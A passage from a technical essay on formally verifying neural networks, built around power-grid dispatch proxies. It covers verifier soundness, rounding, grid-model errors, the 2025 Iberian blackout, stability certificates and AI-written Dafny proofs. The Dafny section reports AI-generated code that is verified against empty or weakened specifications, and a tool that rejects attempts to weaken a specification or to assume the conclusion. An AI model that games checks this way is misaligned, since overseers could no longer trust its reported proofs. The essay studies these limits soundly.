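Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. VNN-COMP includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, almost 180 times as many as the largest grid network. In some of the questions about it, only one pixel can change, which can leave most neurons fixed in one state. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have only 13,000 parameters and five inputs, but when researchers first verified them, some properties took days and some runs never finished.

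The competition's vision transformers better indicate how far verification is from handling language models, which are also transformers. To keep them verifiable, the α,β-CROWN team limited them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and replaced one of the usual components with a simpler one. The models classify only about 60% of a standard set of small images correctly. Verifiers only have to consider changes to each colour value of at most 1/255 of its range. This is a much smaller domain than in the grid problems, where loads vary between 60% and 100% of their maximum. The competition still counts the transformers among its harder networks.

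### How far to trust a verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They treat a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can earn full points if no other tool finds one.

Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU uses 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, so the right answers are known in advance. Every question in SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, contains a hidden counterexample, chosen because standard attacks tend to miss it. Any tool that claims a proof there probably has a bug. A verifier that passes both benchmarks could still be wrong on other problems, just as a proxy that makes no errors on its test set could still overload a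 line on other inputs.

Some competition entries don't offer proofs in every case. SobolBox, which finished 12th of 13 in 2026, estimates a network's output range by sampling and searching, and its developer describes its "safe" results as high-confidence but unsound. Two tools from Vanderbilt University can give probabilistic guarantees for networks that are too large for their exact methods. An operator therefore has to know which method the tool used to produce an answer.

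α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. This supports Dalrymple's expectation that general-purpose AI would soon help build tools for verification. It also makes independent checks more important, because a program can do well in a competition without anyone having examined all of its code.

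Rounding, which Hatfield-Dodds raised as an objection, can also make the running network behave differently from the one in the proof, because the result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A GPU may add up a neuron's inputs in a different order from a CPU, so the same weights can produce slightly different dispatches.

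Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification but were within a small tolerance of it. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. For the town, the claim that the overload never exceeds 2.45 MW for loads up to 100 MW is true. But a load of 100.001 MW gives an overload of 2.45005 MW, and a tolerance of 0.001 MW on the load would allow this as a counterexample.

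Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly within the input domain, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that answers very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

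Rounding usually has little direct effect on the grid. Rounding a voltage near 1 pu to 32 bits changes it by at most about 0.00000006 pu. On a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, this changes the calculated current by about 0.0003 pu, which corresponds to 0.03 MW on the usual base. An operator could cover that with a small margin, but a claim that the violation is exactly zero must allow for it. Giraud and colleagues needed higher precision to train with certified bounds on their two largest grids, which is partly why they used CPUs there. PyRAT, which finished third in both years, is designed to account for rounding in its proofs, though its 2026 description claims this only for CPUs.

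Optimization solvers have numerical tolerances. Venzke and colleagues' optimality conditions use big-M constants of 100,000. If a solver accepts 0.00001 as zero for a binary variable, a constraint with such a constant can be wrong by a whole unit. They therefore checked after solving that the conditions held. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis had to loosen their solver's tolerances to keep it from stalling, and some tests still failed to converge properly. They also set every parameter smaller than 0.001 to zero before verification. This reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%, but the guarantee covers only the altered network, so an operator would have to use that version.

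### Replies to the scaling objection

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify. Giraud and colleagues obtained far lower bounds within the same time limits by training with their worst-case penalties. The competition tests this idea more generally with a benchmark that includes three versions of one network design. One version is trained normally and two are trained for verifiability, and tools have an average of 30 seconds per question. Engineers can also give the network less to learn. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis add a linear approximation of the power-flow equations to the network's output, so the network only has to supply the correction. They use just 100 neurons for 200 buses. These methods suit a proxy that the operator trains, but not a finished network that is too expensive to retrain.

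The proof can also be split by constraint. Checking the current on one line requires only four of the 1,586 outputs of Giraud and colleagues' largest network. This removes almost all of the last layer, but all 750 hidden neurons may still affect those four outputs. About half of the parameters therefore remain before pruning, and a hard proof doesn't become much easier. The number of proofs also grows with the grid, though they are easy to share among machines. At 300 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 limits would take 35 days on one machine or 50 minutes on a thousand.

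GPUs speed up the individual proofs, and ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a machine with one. But if each additional undecided neuron doubled the work, a thousandfold speedup would allow only ten more. Better bounds can help more because they rule out many combinations at once. The α,β-CROWN team reports that a method it added in 2025 can more than halve both the problem size and the running time for verifying that a learned controller is stable.

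Checking a proof may be much easier than finding it. For the town, a verifier might try many slopes before it finds that a slope of 1 proves the 2.45 MW bound, but checking that slope takes only a line or two of arithmetic. For a larger network, the verifier could save its list of splits and the α and β values it used for each piece. A short program could then recompute one bound per piece with exact arithmetic and confirm that the pieces cover the whole domain.

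The operator would have to trust only this short program, as with the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's thesis. The check takes time in proportion to the number of pieces, so it stays fast only if the search ends with a manageable number. If there are too many pieces, the operator can still check one dispatch at a time.

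## How well the equations describe the real grid

Checking dispatches one at a time avoids the problem of scale, but it relies on the same model of the grid as a proof would. If the numbers in that model are wrong, either method can classify a dangerous dispatch as safe.

Suppose engineers repair the town's proxy so that plant A never sends more than 70 MW down the line, and a verifier proves it. On a hot day the line sheds heat more slowly, and its true capacity falls to 67 MW. Whenever the load is 70 MW or more, the line carries 3 MW too much, a larger overload than the 2.45 MW the unrepaired proxy could cause at the original rating. The proof is still valid because it assumes the line can carry 70 MW.

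### What a proof takes as given

The power flow equations themselves are not in doubt. To use them, though, engineers have to supply the grid's topology, the electrical parameters of each line, the equipment ratings and the measured demand. They also have to assume that plants produce what the dispatch tells them to. The table shows what some errors would do to the town when the meter reads 100 MW and the repaired proxy assigns 30 MW to plant B:

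| Assumption | Possible error | Overload on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | One of the line's two circuits is out, which halves its capacity | 35 MW |
| Rating | Heat cuts the capacity to 67 MW | 3 MW |
| Demand | The true load is 101 MW | 1 MW |
| Plants follow instructions | B produces 28 MW | 2 MW |

The last three errors are small, but they add up to 6 MW if they occur together, because plant A, the slack generator, covers every shortfall over the same line.

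An error of 1% in the measured demand is realistic. Grid voltages and currents are too large to measure directly, so instrument transformers scale them down first. Varghese and Pal (2025), in *System-wide Instrument Transformer Calibration and Line Parameter Estimation Using PMU Data*, give a maximum magnitude error of 0.5% for transformers in a common accuracy class. Power is the product of voltage and current, so a 0.5% error in each can produce a 1% error in power. Ageing and weather can make the transformers less accurate, and *Power System Steady-State Estimation Revisited* (2025) lists further errors from the cabling and the measuring unit's clock.

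Line parameters can be much further off. Varghese and Pal cite earlier work which found that these parameters change over time but stay within 30% of the values in the utility's database. Davis, Dutta and colleagues (2013) estimated line parameters from a North American utility's historical data. They warn that the grid model is "often assumed known" although it may contain errors.

In the town, a wrong reactance doesn't change the flow, because the power has only one path. In Chatzivasileiadis's three-bus loop, it changes the share of the power from bus 2 to bus 1 that flows through bus 3. That share is a third according to the database values, but if each line's true reactance can be up to 30% higher or lower, the true share can be anywhere between 21% and 48%. It reaches these extremes only when the direct line's reactance is off by the full 30% in one direction and the other two are off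 by the full 30% in the opposite direction.

A steady-state analysis also leaves out several things, all of which mattered in Spain. The equations describe the grid after it has settled, so they can't show whether it will settle. They don't include oscillations, the way automatic controllers at different plants react to one another, or protection relays, which disconnect a plant or line when a voltage or current passes a set threshold. Operators do study equipment failures, but only those on a list they draw up in advance.

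### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, this was the first blackout in continental Europe's interconnected grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose. Bialek notes in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026) that engineers had mostly worried about low voltage.

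Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line does both, because its capacitance produces a nearly constant amount while its inductance absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 50 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 80, for a net absorption of 30. If operators connect an identical line beside it, each carries half the current and absorbs only 20 Mvar. Together the two lines produce 100 Mvar and absorb 40, for a net production of 60, so connecting a line can raise the voltage.

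Voltage, power and frequency oscillated for about five minutes from 12:03 and about three minutes from 12:19. Bialek attributes the first episode to the controls of a renewable plant and the second to a well-known pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. To damp the oscillations, Spanish operators reconnected lines they had switched off, ten by Bialek's count and 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). They also cut exports to France, which reduced the current on other lines, and disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations died down, and the voltage rose but stayed below Spain's limit of 435 kV for the 400 kV grid.

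The rest took less than a minute and a half. This timeline combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, with details from Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, which they have since updated to draw on the final report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting plants that were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar |
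| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each loss made the next more likely. The renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that the first reduction of 500 MW removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. Each plant that then disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further at the remaining plants.

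Other controls were too weak or too slow. According to ENTSO-E, some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to reconnect shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service at 12:32. Automatic systems cut off consumers to stop the fall in frequency, but this reduced the current on the lines and raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking this load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

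### What a verified dispatch could have covered

A proof about DC-OPF would have been irrelevant, because DC-OPF fixes voltages and ignores reactive power. A proof about AC-OPF could have covered part of the sequence:

| Step | Could a steady-state AC proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Oscillations | No, because they are dynamic |
| Higher voltage after operators reconnect lines and cut exports | Yes, if the domain includes the new topology and flows |
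| Renewable output falls by 500 MW | The settled voltage, yes, if the model ties reactive power to output; the speed of the rise, no |
| Conventional plants absorb too little | Only if the domain allows them to disobey |
| Relays disconnect plants | Only if the specification includes the relays' thresholds and the voltages they measure |
| Loss of synchronism | No |

An AC proof could thus have helped operators keep a larger margin before the final minute. But a proof that voltages stay below the legal limit would not have been enough, because they were still below it while the cascade was under way. Bialek points out that transmission voltages in Spain were below 435 kV until 12:33:18. By then, Spain had already lost 2.5 GW of generation, according to Gouverneur's (2025) presentation of the factual report, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*.

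Even a stricter limit might have missed the first trip. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within Portugal's 420 kV limit. The relay acted on overvoltage, but Albustami and Taha explain that such relays generally measure the voltage inside a plant or its local network, which can differ from the voltage the grid operator monitors. According to ENTSO-E, many protection settings also didn't follow the rules or didn't suit the system's needs.

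The incident scale that European operators use has a similar gap. The chapter on classification in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reports that Spain's voltage was above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so by that criterion Spain had none. The earlier oscillations didn't meet any of the scale's criteria either.

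Little of this was public on 5 June 2025, when Dalrymple used the blackout to argue for AI with safety proofs. He noted that the authorities were still investigating, and reported that experts at Spain's grid operator thought the cause was probably fluctuating renewable supply and synchronization problems. He suggested that AI could help by choosing better times to charge storage and by keeping renewable sources from disturbing the grid's frequency.

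Thirteen days later, the operator, Red Eléctrica, attributed the blackout to voltage control and ruled out a lack of inertia as the cause (*The SO presents its report*, 2025). Inertia is the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy rotating generators provide. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the expert panel's finding that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control, and that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

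Dalrymple's wider argument doesn't depend on the early explanation. The cascade was too fast for people to respond, so a controller that reacts in milliseconds might have helped if it could command enough reactive power. But a specification based on the early explanation would have focused on the wrong quantities. His sample requirement, a minimum voltage, was met even as the voltage climbed towards the collapse. Adding an upper limit is easy, and AC-OPF already has one. It was harder to know in advance that the relevant upper limit was a relay setting inside a plant.

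### Wider domains and more failures

Defenders of verification can reply that a proof can cover a range of values for any uncertain number in the model, as with the losses on the town's line. If that line's limit could be anywhere from 67 to 70 MW, the certified bound for the unrepaired proxy rises from 2.45 to 5.45 MW. If engineers instead repair the proxy to keep the line within 67 MW, it never overloads the line, but at full load 3 MW has to come from plant B instead of A. That raises the cost from $2,900 to $2,990 an hour, even on cool days when the line could carry the extra power.

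The cost of this caution grows with the uncertainty. Suppose the route through bus 3 in the three-bus example can carry 30 MW, and a megawatt from bus 2 replaces one at bus 1 that costs $30 an hour more:

| Possible error in each reactance | Share of power through bus 3 | Largest transfer that is always safe | Extra cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 90 MW | – |
| ±10% | 29–38% | 79 MW | $330 |
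| ±20% | 25–43% | 70 MW | $600 |
| ±30% | 21–48% | 62 MW | $830 |

Widening the domain also makes the proof harder. If the reactances can vary, even DC line flows become nonlinear, because the verifier has to multiply one unknown by another. This brings back some of the difficulty of AC-OPF.

Missing data can prevent any conclusion. Albustami and Taha developed a method that predicts which relays will trip after an event, with bounds on any uncertain relay settings or measurements. Suppose an event would raise the voltage at a relay to 1.08 per unit. If the operator knows that the relay trips at 1.10, they can conclude that the plant will stay connected. If they know only that the threshold is between 1.05 and 1.15, the event might disconnect the plant. The method then correctly classifies the data as insufficient, but the operator must still choose between an expensive precaution and an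 unknown risk.

Another reply is to include equipment failures in the specification. Operators commonly require N−1 security, meaning the grid must survive the loss of any single element. If the town's plant B fails when the load is 100 MW, the whole load has to come over a line that can carry only 70 MW. No dispatch can avoid this overload, so the town is not N−1 secure at loads above 70 MW unless it builds more capacity or agrees to cut off some consumers. For a larger grid, the verifier would repeat the proof for each failure in the specification.

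Red Eléctrica says that the events of 28 April "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It has an interest in this conclusion, because a grid operator is not expected to withstand every combination of failures. But the number of failures depends on what we count as one. If the Granada trip raised the voltage enough to trip other relays, it partly caused the later losses. Albustami and Taha note that the usual real-time N−1 analysis calculates steady-state flows and transmission voltages but ignores the thresholds of overvoltage relays inside plants. A grid can therefore pass this analysis even if one trip would set off several more.

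Such an analysis also depends on assumptions about how plants behave. A generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and another replaced it overnight. Gouverneur reports that on the morning of 28 April the operator concluded from its security assessment that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica says its daily calculations always assumed that every plant complied with the rules on voltage control. A formal proof based on the same assumption would have made the calculation more rigorous without making the plants absorb more reactive power.

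### Models of the seconds after a fault

Albustami and Taha's method addresses the missing dynamics. For each possible event, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short period in which the relay could act. It counts only the controls that can respond in time, so a reactor that operators switch by hand doesn't count as protection against a cascade that lasts seconds. If the controls are sufficient, it also finds the cheapest fast change in reactive power that keeps the voltage at every relay below its threshold.

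In tests on four benchmark grids and a 2,000-bus grid that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, the method flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' time window, and it never declared a plant safe that then tripped in that window. This is good evidence that operators could detect such a cascade before it starts. However, the tests compared the method with more detailed simulations, so they support its approximations and not the accuracy of the simulated grid. The method also linearizes the grid's behaviour between switching events, so a proof for the real grid would need a bound on the resulting error.

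Bialek doubts that anyone has a good enough model yet. Traditional generators behave according to the physics of large rotating machines, whereas solar and wind plants connect through inverters, whose behaviour depends on software. Engineers understand single inverters well, but not what thousands of them do together. In 2021, voltage oscillations in northern Scotland, where wind farms dominate, appeared and disappeared for no apparent reason. A sound overapproximation would have to allow for such behaviour, and it's unclear how anyone would choose its limits before understanding the cause.

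### Detecting when an assumption fails

The continuous monitoring that Dalrymple proposes could detect when the grid stops matching the model. For the town, a temperature sensor on the line could show when its capacity drops to 67 MW. The operator could then lower the limit only on hot days and avoid the extra $90 an hour on cool ones.

Monitoring could have given some warning in Spain that conventional plants were not absorbing as much reactive power as the operator asked for, contrary to what had been assumed, because measurements showed the shortfall. The operator could have responded by bringing another plant into service, although that takes time. Bialek reports that an additional plant was instructed to connect on 28 April but was not ready before the blackout.

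An alarm alone would have been useless in the final minute. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only generators with automatic voltage control and certain fast electronic devices could have limited the voltage rise. A monitor therefore has to trigger an automatic backup that still works in the conditions that made the original model fail. That backup could also create new risks, since the measures against the oscillations worked as intended and still moved the grid closer to a different failure.

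A monitor can also check only what it measures. The operator had limited visibility of generators below 1 MW, such as rooftop solar panels, and in some cases investigators had no record of the voltage where a plant connected to the grid. Gouverneur says that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution operators and generation companies, and that some of the data was still missing in October. A runtime monitor would need much of that information within seconds.

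Errors in the instruments complicate the task further. Engineers need accurate instrument transformers to estimate a line's parameters from live measurements, but remote methods for calibrating those transformers have usually required the line parameters. Varghese and Pal estimate the parameters and calibrate the transformers together, starting from one high-quality meter and working outwards through the connected lines. They tested this on a simulated 118-bus grid and on field data from a US power company. If such methods work widely, they could make the 30% range much narrower, and a robust proof would become easier.

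Regulators could require companies to keep their models accurate and their equipment in line with them. Spain already had some of the necessary rules, but there was evidence before April 2025 that the grid didn't behave as expected under those rules. Conventional plants had to follow the required reactive power at least 75% of the time, but they faced no financial penalty if they didn't. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, says that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and consumers, even in steady operation.

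UKERC says that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants as a problem but was still waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements. Spain began authorising these plants to control voltage in October 2025. This should make the grid safer, but the plants' reactive power now responds to the voltage, which changes the equations. Any proof based on the old fixed ratio would need redoing.

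The grid is therefore well specified, but more narrowly than its reputation suggests. For a settled grid with known equipment, the equations are reliable and the limits are numerical, which is more than most fields have. The model is less reliable on line parameters and on whether plants follow instructions, though better measurement and enforcement could improve both. It is least reliable on relays and interacting inverters in the seconds after a disturbance, which is where the Iberian grid failed. A proof can rule out the neural network as a cause of unsafe dispatches, but an operator would still need most of today's margins because they also protect against errors in the grid model.

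## Which AI systems share the conditions that make the grid provable

Despite the errors in grid models, engineers can state what a dispatch should satisfy and calculate whether it does. Six conditions make this possible:

- **Numeric inputs in a bounded domain.** The proxy receives a list of loads, each within a known range.
- **Agreed limits.** Engineers have already settled the line ratings, plant ranges and voltage bands.
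- **Known equations.** Power flow links a dispatch to the quantities that have limits.
- **A small, fixed network.** A proxy has a few hundred neurons, and its weights don't change after the proof.
- **A cheap check of each output.** One power-flow calculation shows whether a dispatch breaks a limit.
- **A working fallback.** A conventional solver can replace a dispatch that fails.

A proof in advance relies on bounded inputs, agreed limits, known equations and a small network. An operator who instead checks each output still needs the limits and the equations, along with a check that takes little computation and a fallback. The inputs can then be of any kind and the network of any size.

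The table compares grid dispatch with four other cases. The first is the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. The second is learned controllers that come with a learned certificate, a function that proves they are stable or safe. The third is software that AI writes together with machine-checkable proofs. The fourth is general language-model agents, which carry out open-ended tasks with tools such as a web browser.

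| Condition | Grid dispatch | ACAS Xu | Controllers with certificates | AI-written software with proofs | General language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded numeric inputs | yes | yes, five numbers | yes, the system's state | formally defined, not always numeric | no, any text or file |
| Agreed limits | yes | for selected situations | often, such as a frequency band | only what someone has specified | for few tasks |
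| Known equations | yes, with uncertain data | for the aircraft, not the other pilot's choices | a model or simulator | yes, the rules of the programming language | no |
| Small, fixed network | yes | yes, 300 neurons each | usually | no, but the proof is about the program | no |
| Cheap check of each output | yes | for the written rules | often, once the certificate is proven | yes, if the program comes with a proof | for some outputs, such as a dispatch |
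| Working fallback | a solver | the original table | sometimes a backup controller | reject the program | stop and ask a person, if the action is reversible |

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is the closest match to the grid. The original system looks up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, much as a proxy imitates a solver. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: no alert, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

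In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on these networks. One property was that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. This is a clear rule about numeric inputs, so a verifier can check it for every distance, angle and speed it covers.

However, the rule covers only one piece of advice, not whether the aircraft avoid a collision. Proving that they do would require a model of how both aircraft move over many seconds, including what the other pilot might do. A proof about a single dispatch has the same limitation.

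### A certificate for behaviour over time

Control engineers often use a Lyapunov function to prove claims about how a system behaves over time. The function assigns a number to every state of the system, rather like its energy. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its target, the system must settle there.

Suppose a controller halves x, the deviation from a target, at every step. Then V = x² falls by three quarters each step, because (0.5x)² = 0.25x². If x starts at 1, V goes from 1 to 0.25 to 0.0625, and after ten steps it is below one millionth. V is zero only at the target, so x approaches the target from any starting point. This proof covers every starting point and any number of steps, whereas a simulation run covers one starting point for a limited time.

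Many systems settle only if they start close enough to the target. If x moves to 0.5x + 0.5x³, V falls only while x is between −1 and 1. From 0.9, x moves to 0.81 and then towards zero, but from 1.1 it moves to 1.22 and then further away. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, calls the set of starting states that lead to the target the region of attraction. A Lyapunov function proves that a set of states lies inside this region, provided the system can't leave the set.

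It is usually harder to find such a function than to check it. Suppose a system has two variables, and x moves to 0.5x + 2y while y moves to 0.5y. It always settles, but V = x² + y² doesn't prove this, because V rises from 1 to 4.25 when the system starts at x = 0, y = 1. V = x² + 5y² fails at the same point, rising from 5 to 5.25. V = x² + 10y² works. In one step it falls by

0.75x² − 2xy + 3.5y² = 0.75(x − 4y/3)² + 2.17y²

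(with the last coefficient rounded), which is positive unless both variables are zero. Someone had to search for the 10, but anyone can check the result in a few lines without knowing how they found it.

For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to represent V. Training covers only sampled states, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out, so a verifier has to check the trained function. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a tool that repeatedly trains a candidate, looks for a state where the candidate fails, and uses any such state to train a better one.

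However, the same paper proves that checking a piecewise-linear neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which puts it in the same class of difficulty as proving that a ReLU network never breaks a limit. Ammann is right that checking a certificate can take far less computation than finding one, but checking a large neural certificate may still take too much.

One way to avoid a long search is to test a finite grid of points and bound how much the result can change between them. Suppose V falls by 0.2 at some point, and the size of the fall can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. V must then fall everywhere within 0.1 of that point. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) applies this idea to the power supply of electric railways, including networks that were too large for search-based verifiers. The number of points needed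 can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Certificates for power-system controllers

A related certificate, the barrier function, proves that a system stays within limits but not that it settles. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) use h = (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v) for a voltage v, which is positive inside the permitted band and negative outside it. Their safety filter takes the command from any existing controller, including a learned one, and changes it as little as possible to keep h from becoming negative. They construct their barriers by formula, and note that the developers of an earlier power-grid controller had checked its learned barriers only empirically.

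To prove safety in advance, the researchers compute a region that contains every state the controlled grid could reach. On a test system with four generators, they proved that the generators' voltages stay within the band for 1.5 seconds while the load rises by 2%, allowing for a forecast error of 1%. On a 39-bus grid, they proved that all ten generators stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal frequency for 2.5 seconds in a similar event. The second proof took about eight minutes. On a 140-bus grid, a preparatory calculation didn't finish in a practical amount of time.

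These proofs include the dynamics that a proof about a dispatch leaves out, but they cover only mild events. When the load on the 39-bus grid rose by 20%, the simulated grid collapsed without the filter. With the filter it survived, but the controls weren't strong enough to keep the voltage within the permitted band, so no safety proof was possible. The method also excludes protection logic and controls that hit their limits. Protection relays disconnected many of the plants in Spain, so such a certificate would not have covered that part of the blackout.

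In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certify the safety of much larger systems by using monotonicity. A system is monotone if raising any variable or input never lowers a later state. For example, the rule that halves x is monotone, so testing x = 1 is enough to prove that x never exceeds 1 from any start between 0 and 1. With thousands of variables, testing the extreme corners of a few boxes can replace testing a vast number of points.

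Alavi and colleagues trained and proved a barrier certificate for a network of 13,659 oscillators in 787 seconds. On the same problem, one competing method did not converge within 12 hours and another ran out of memory. The oscillators are connected like the buses of a real grid model, but each has an angle and no voltage magnitude. The theory also requires every state above an unsafe one to be unsafe. That suits an upper limit on an angle but not a voltage band, since raising a voltage that is too low can make it safe. The researchers point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but all their large tests use systems that are already monotone.

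*Power System CBFs* thus uses detailed equations on small grids, while Alavi and colleagues use simple equations on a large network. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) takes a third approach, with a weaker guarantee. It uses a neural Lyapunov function to prove that inverters settle from a core set of states, then extends this set with a statistical model. Outside the core, the model gives only a probability that the inverters will settle.

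### Proofs that AI writes for code

Software meets one of the six conditions better than the grid does because a programming language has exact rules. A proof about a program therefore doesn't depend on uncertain measurements, provided the compiler and computer follow those rules. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark, describes a verified program as a combination of code, specification and proof.

In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, a programmer writes what a piece of code may assume and what it must ensure. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, with the specification that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. In this case, the invariant is that the sum after i steps equals i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both sides are zero,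 and adding i + 1 to both sides gives the same formula for the next step. Like a Lyapunov function, an invariant can be hard to find but easy to check.

A language model can therefore propose the code and the invariant, and Dafny checks whether the proof is valid, so nobody has to verify the model itself. AxDafny does this in a loop, returning Dafny's error messages to the model for up to 20 attempts. It also rejects attempts that weaken the specification or tell Dafny to assume what it should prove.

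Success rates depend heavily on the task and the language. In the table, the earliest DafnyBench result comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). The figures for the 2025 vericoding benchmark, which has more than 12,000 problems, come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports the comparison on 77 matched tasks. Verus is a verifier for Rust programs, and Lean is a proof assistant that requires more explicit proofs.

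| Task | AI system | Proven |
|---|---|---|
| Restore missing proof steps in 782 Dafny programs (DafnyBench) | Claude 3 Opus | 68% |
| The same | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |
| Write and prove solutions to 250 competition problems in Dafny | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 11.6% |
| The same | AxDafny | 56.4% |
| Vericoding benchmark | at least one of several models | Dafny 82.2%, Verus 44.3%, Lean 26.8% |
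| 77 matched algorithm tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | Dafny 40.3%, Verus 24.7%, Lean 7.8% |
| The same, in Lean | *Goedel-Code-Prover* | 62.3% |

AxDafny's rate fell from 75% on the easy competition problems to 28% on the hard ones. Most of these programs are also short. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that programs in some earlier benchmarks average only about 19 lines. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that the share of problems with code that passes the tests quickly approaches 100%, while the share with a proof rises much more slowly. Proving a program correct is therefore still harder than writing one that passes the tests.

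### What the specifications left out

Breen and colleagues also ran the verified programs on the original competition tests. Of 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. Another 83 were too slow and six used too much memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The specifications described the correct answer without limiting time or memory, so the AI could write programs that were easy to prove but slow to run. Some of the slowness came from translating the programs from Dafny into Python.

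A proof can also succeed because there is little to prove. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating code through Dafny and tested it on 164 simple problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny verified only basic properties, such as that the program finishes. Just 1.9% referred to a condition defined in a separate specification.

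That last figure may make the method look worse than it is, because a programmer can write a good condition directly in the code. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this, and they blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" rate rather than the method. Their own system requires a link to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some specifications may not have matched the task, though faults in the tests or the tools could also have contributed.

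*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains that this problem is hard to remove because there is no independent standard against which to check the specification. If a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if every repeated number should disappear, 1, 3, 4. A verifier can prove that a program produces either result, but only the user knows which one they meant.

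Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In the town, the equivalent mistake would be to require at most 70 MW on the line but forget that supply must equal demand. Shutting down both plants would then be provably acceptable. Engineers wouldn't make that mistake with OPF, because they have used and corrected its constraints for decades, but a new program's specification usually has no such history.

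Lahiri thinks AI can help users express what they want. One method generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which they give different answers, and asks the user which answer is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Another method changes correct answers slightly and tests whether the specification rejects the altered versions. Researchers used it to find the fault in the common-elements example. Both methods have mainly worked on small, self-contained problems. Lahiri asks what a specification would even mean for a machine learning pipeline, or for software that responds to events in an unpredictable order.

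### Language-model agents in grid operation

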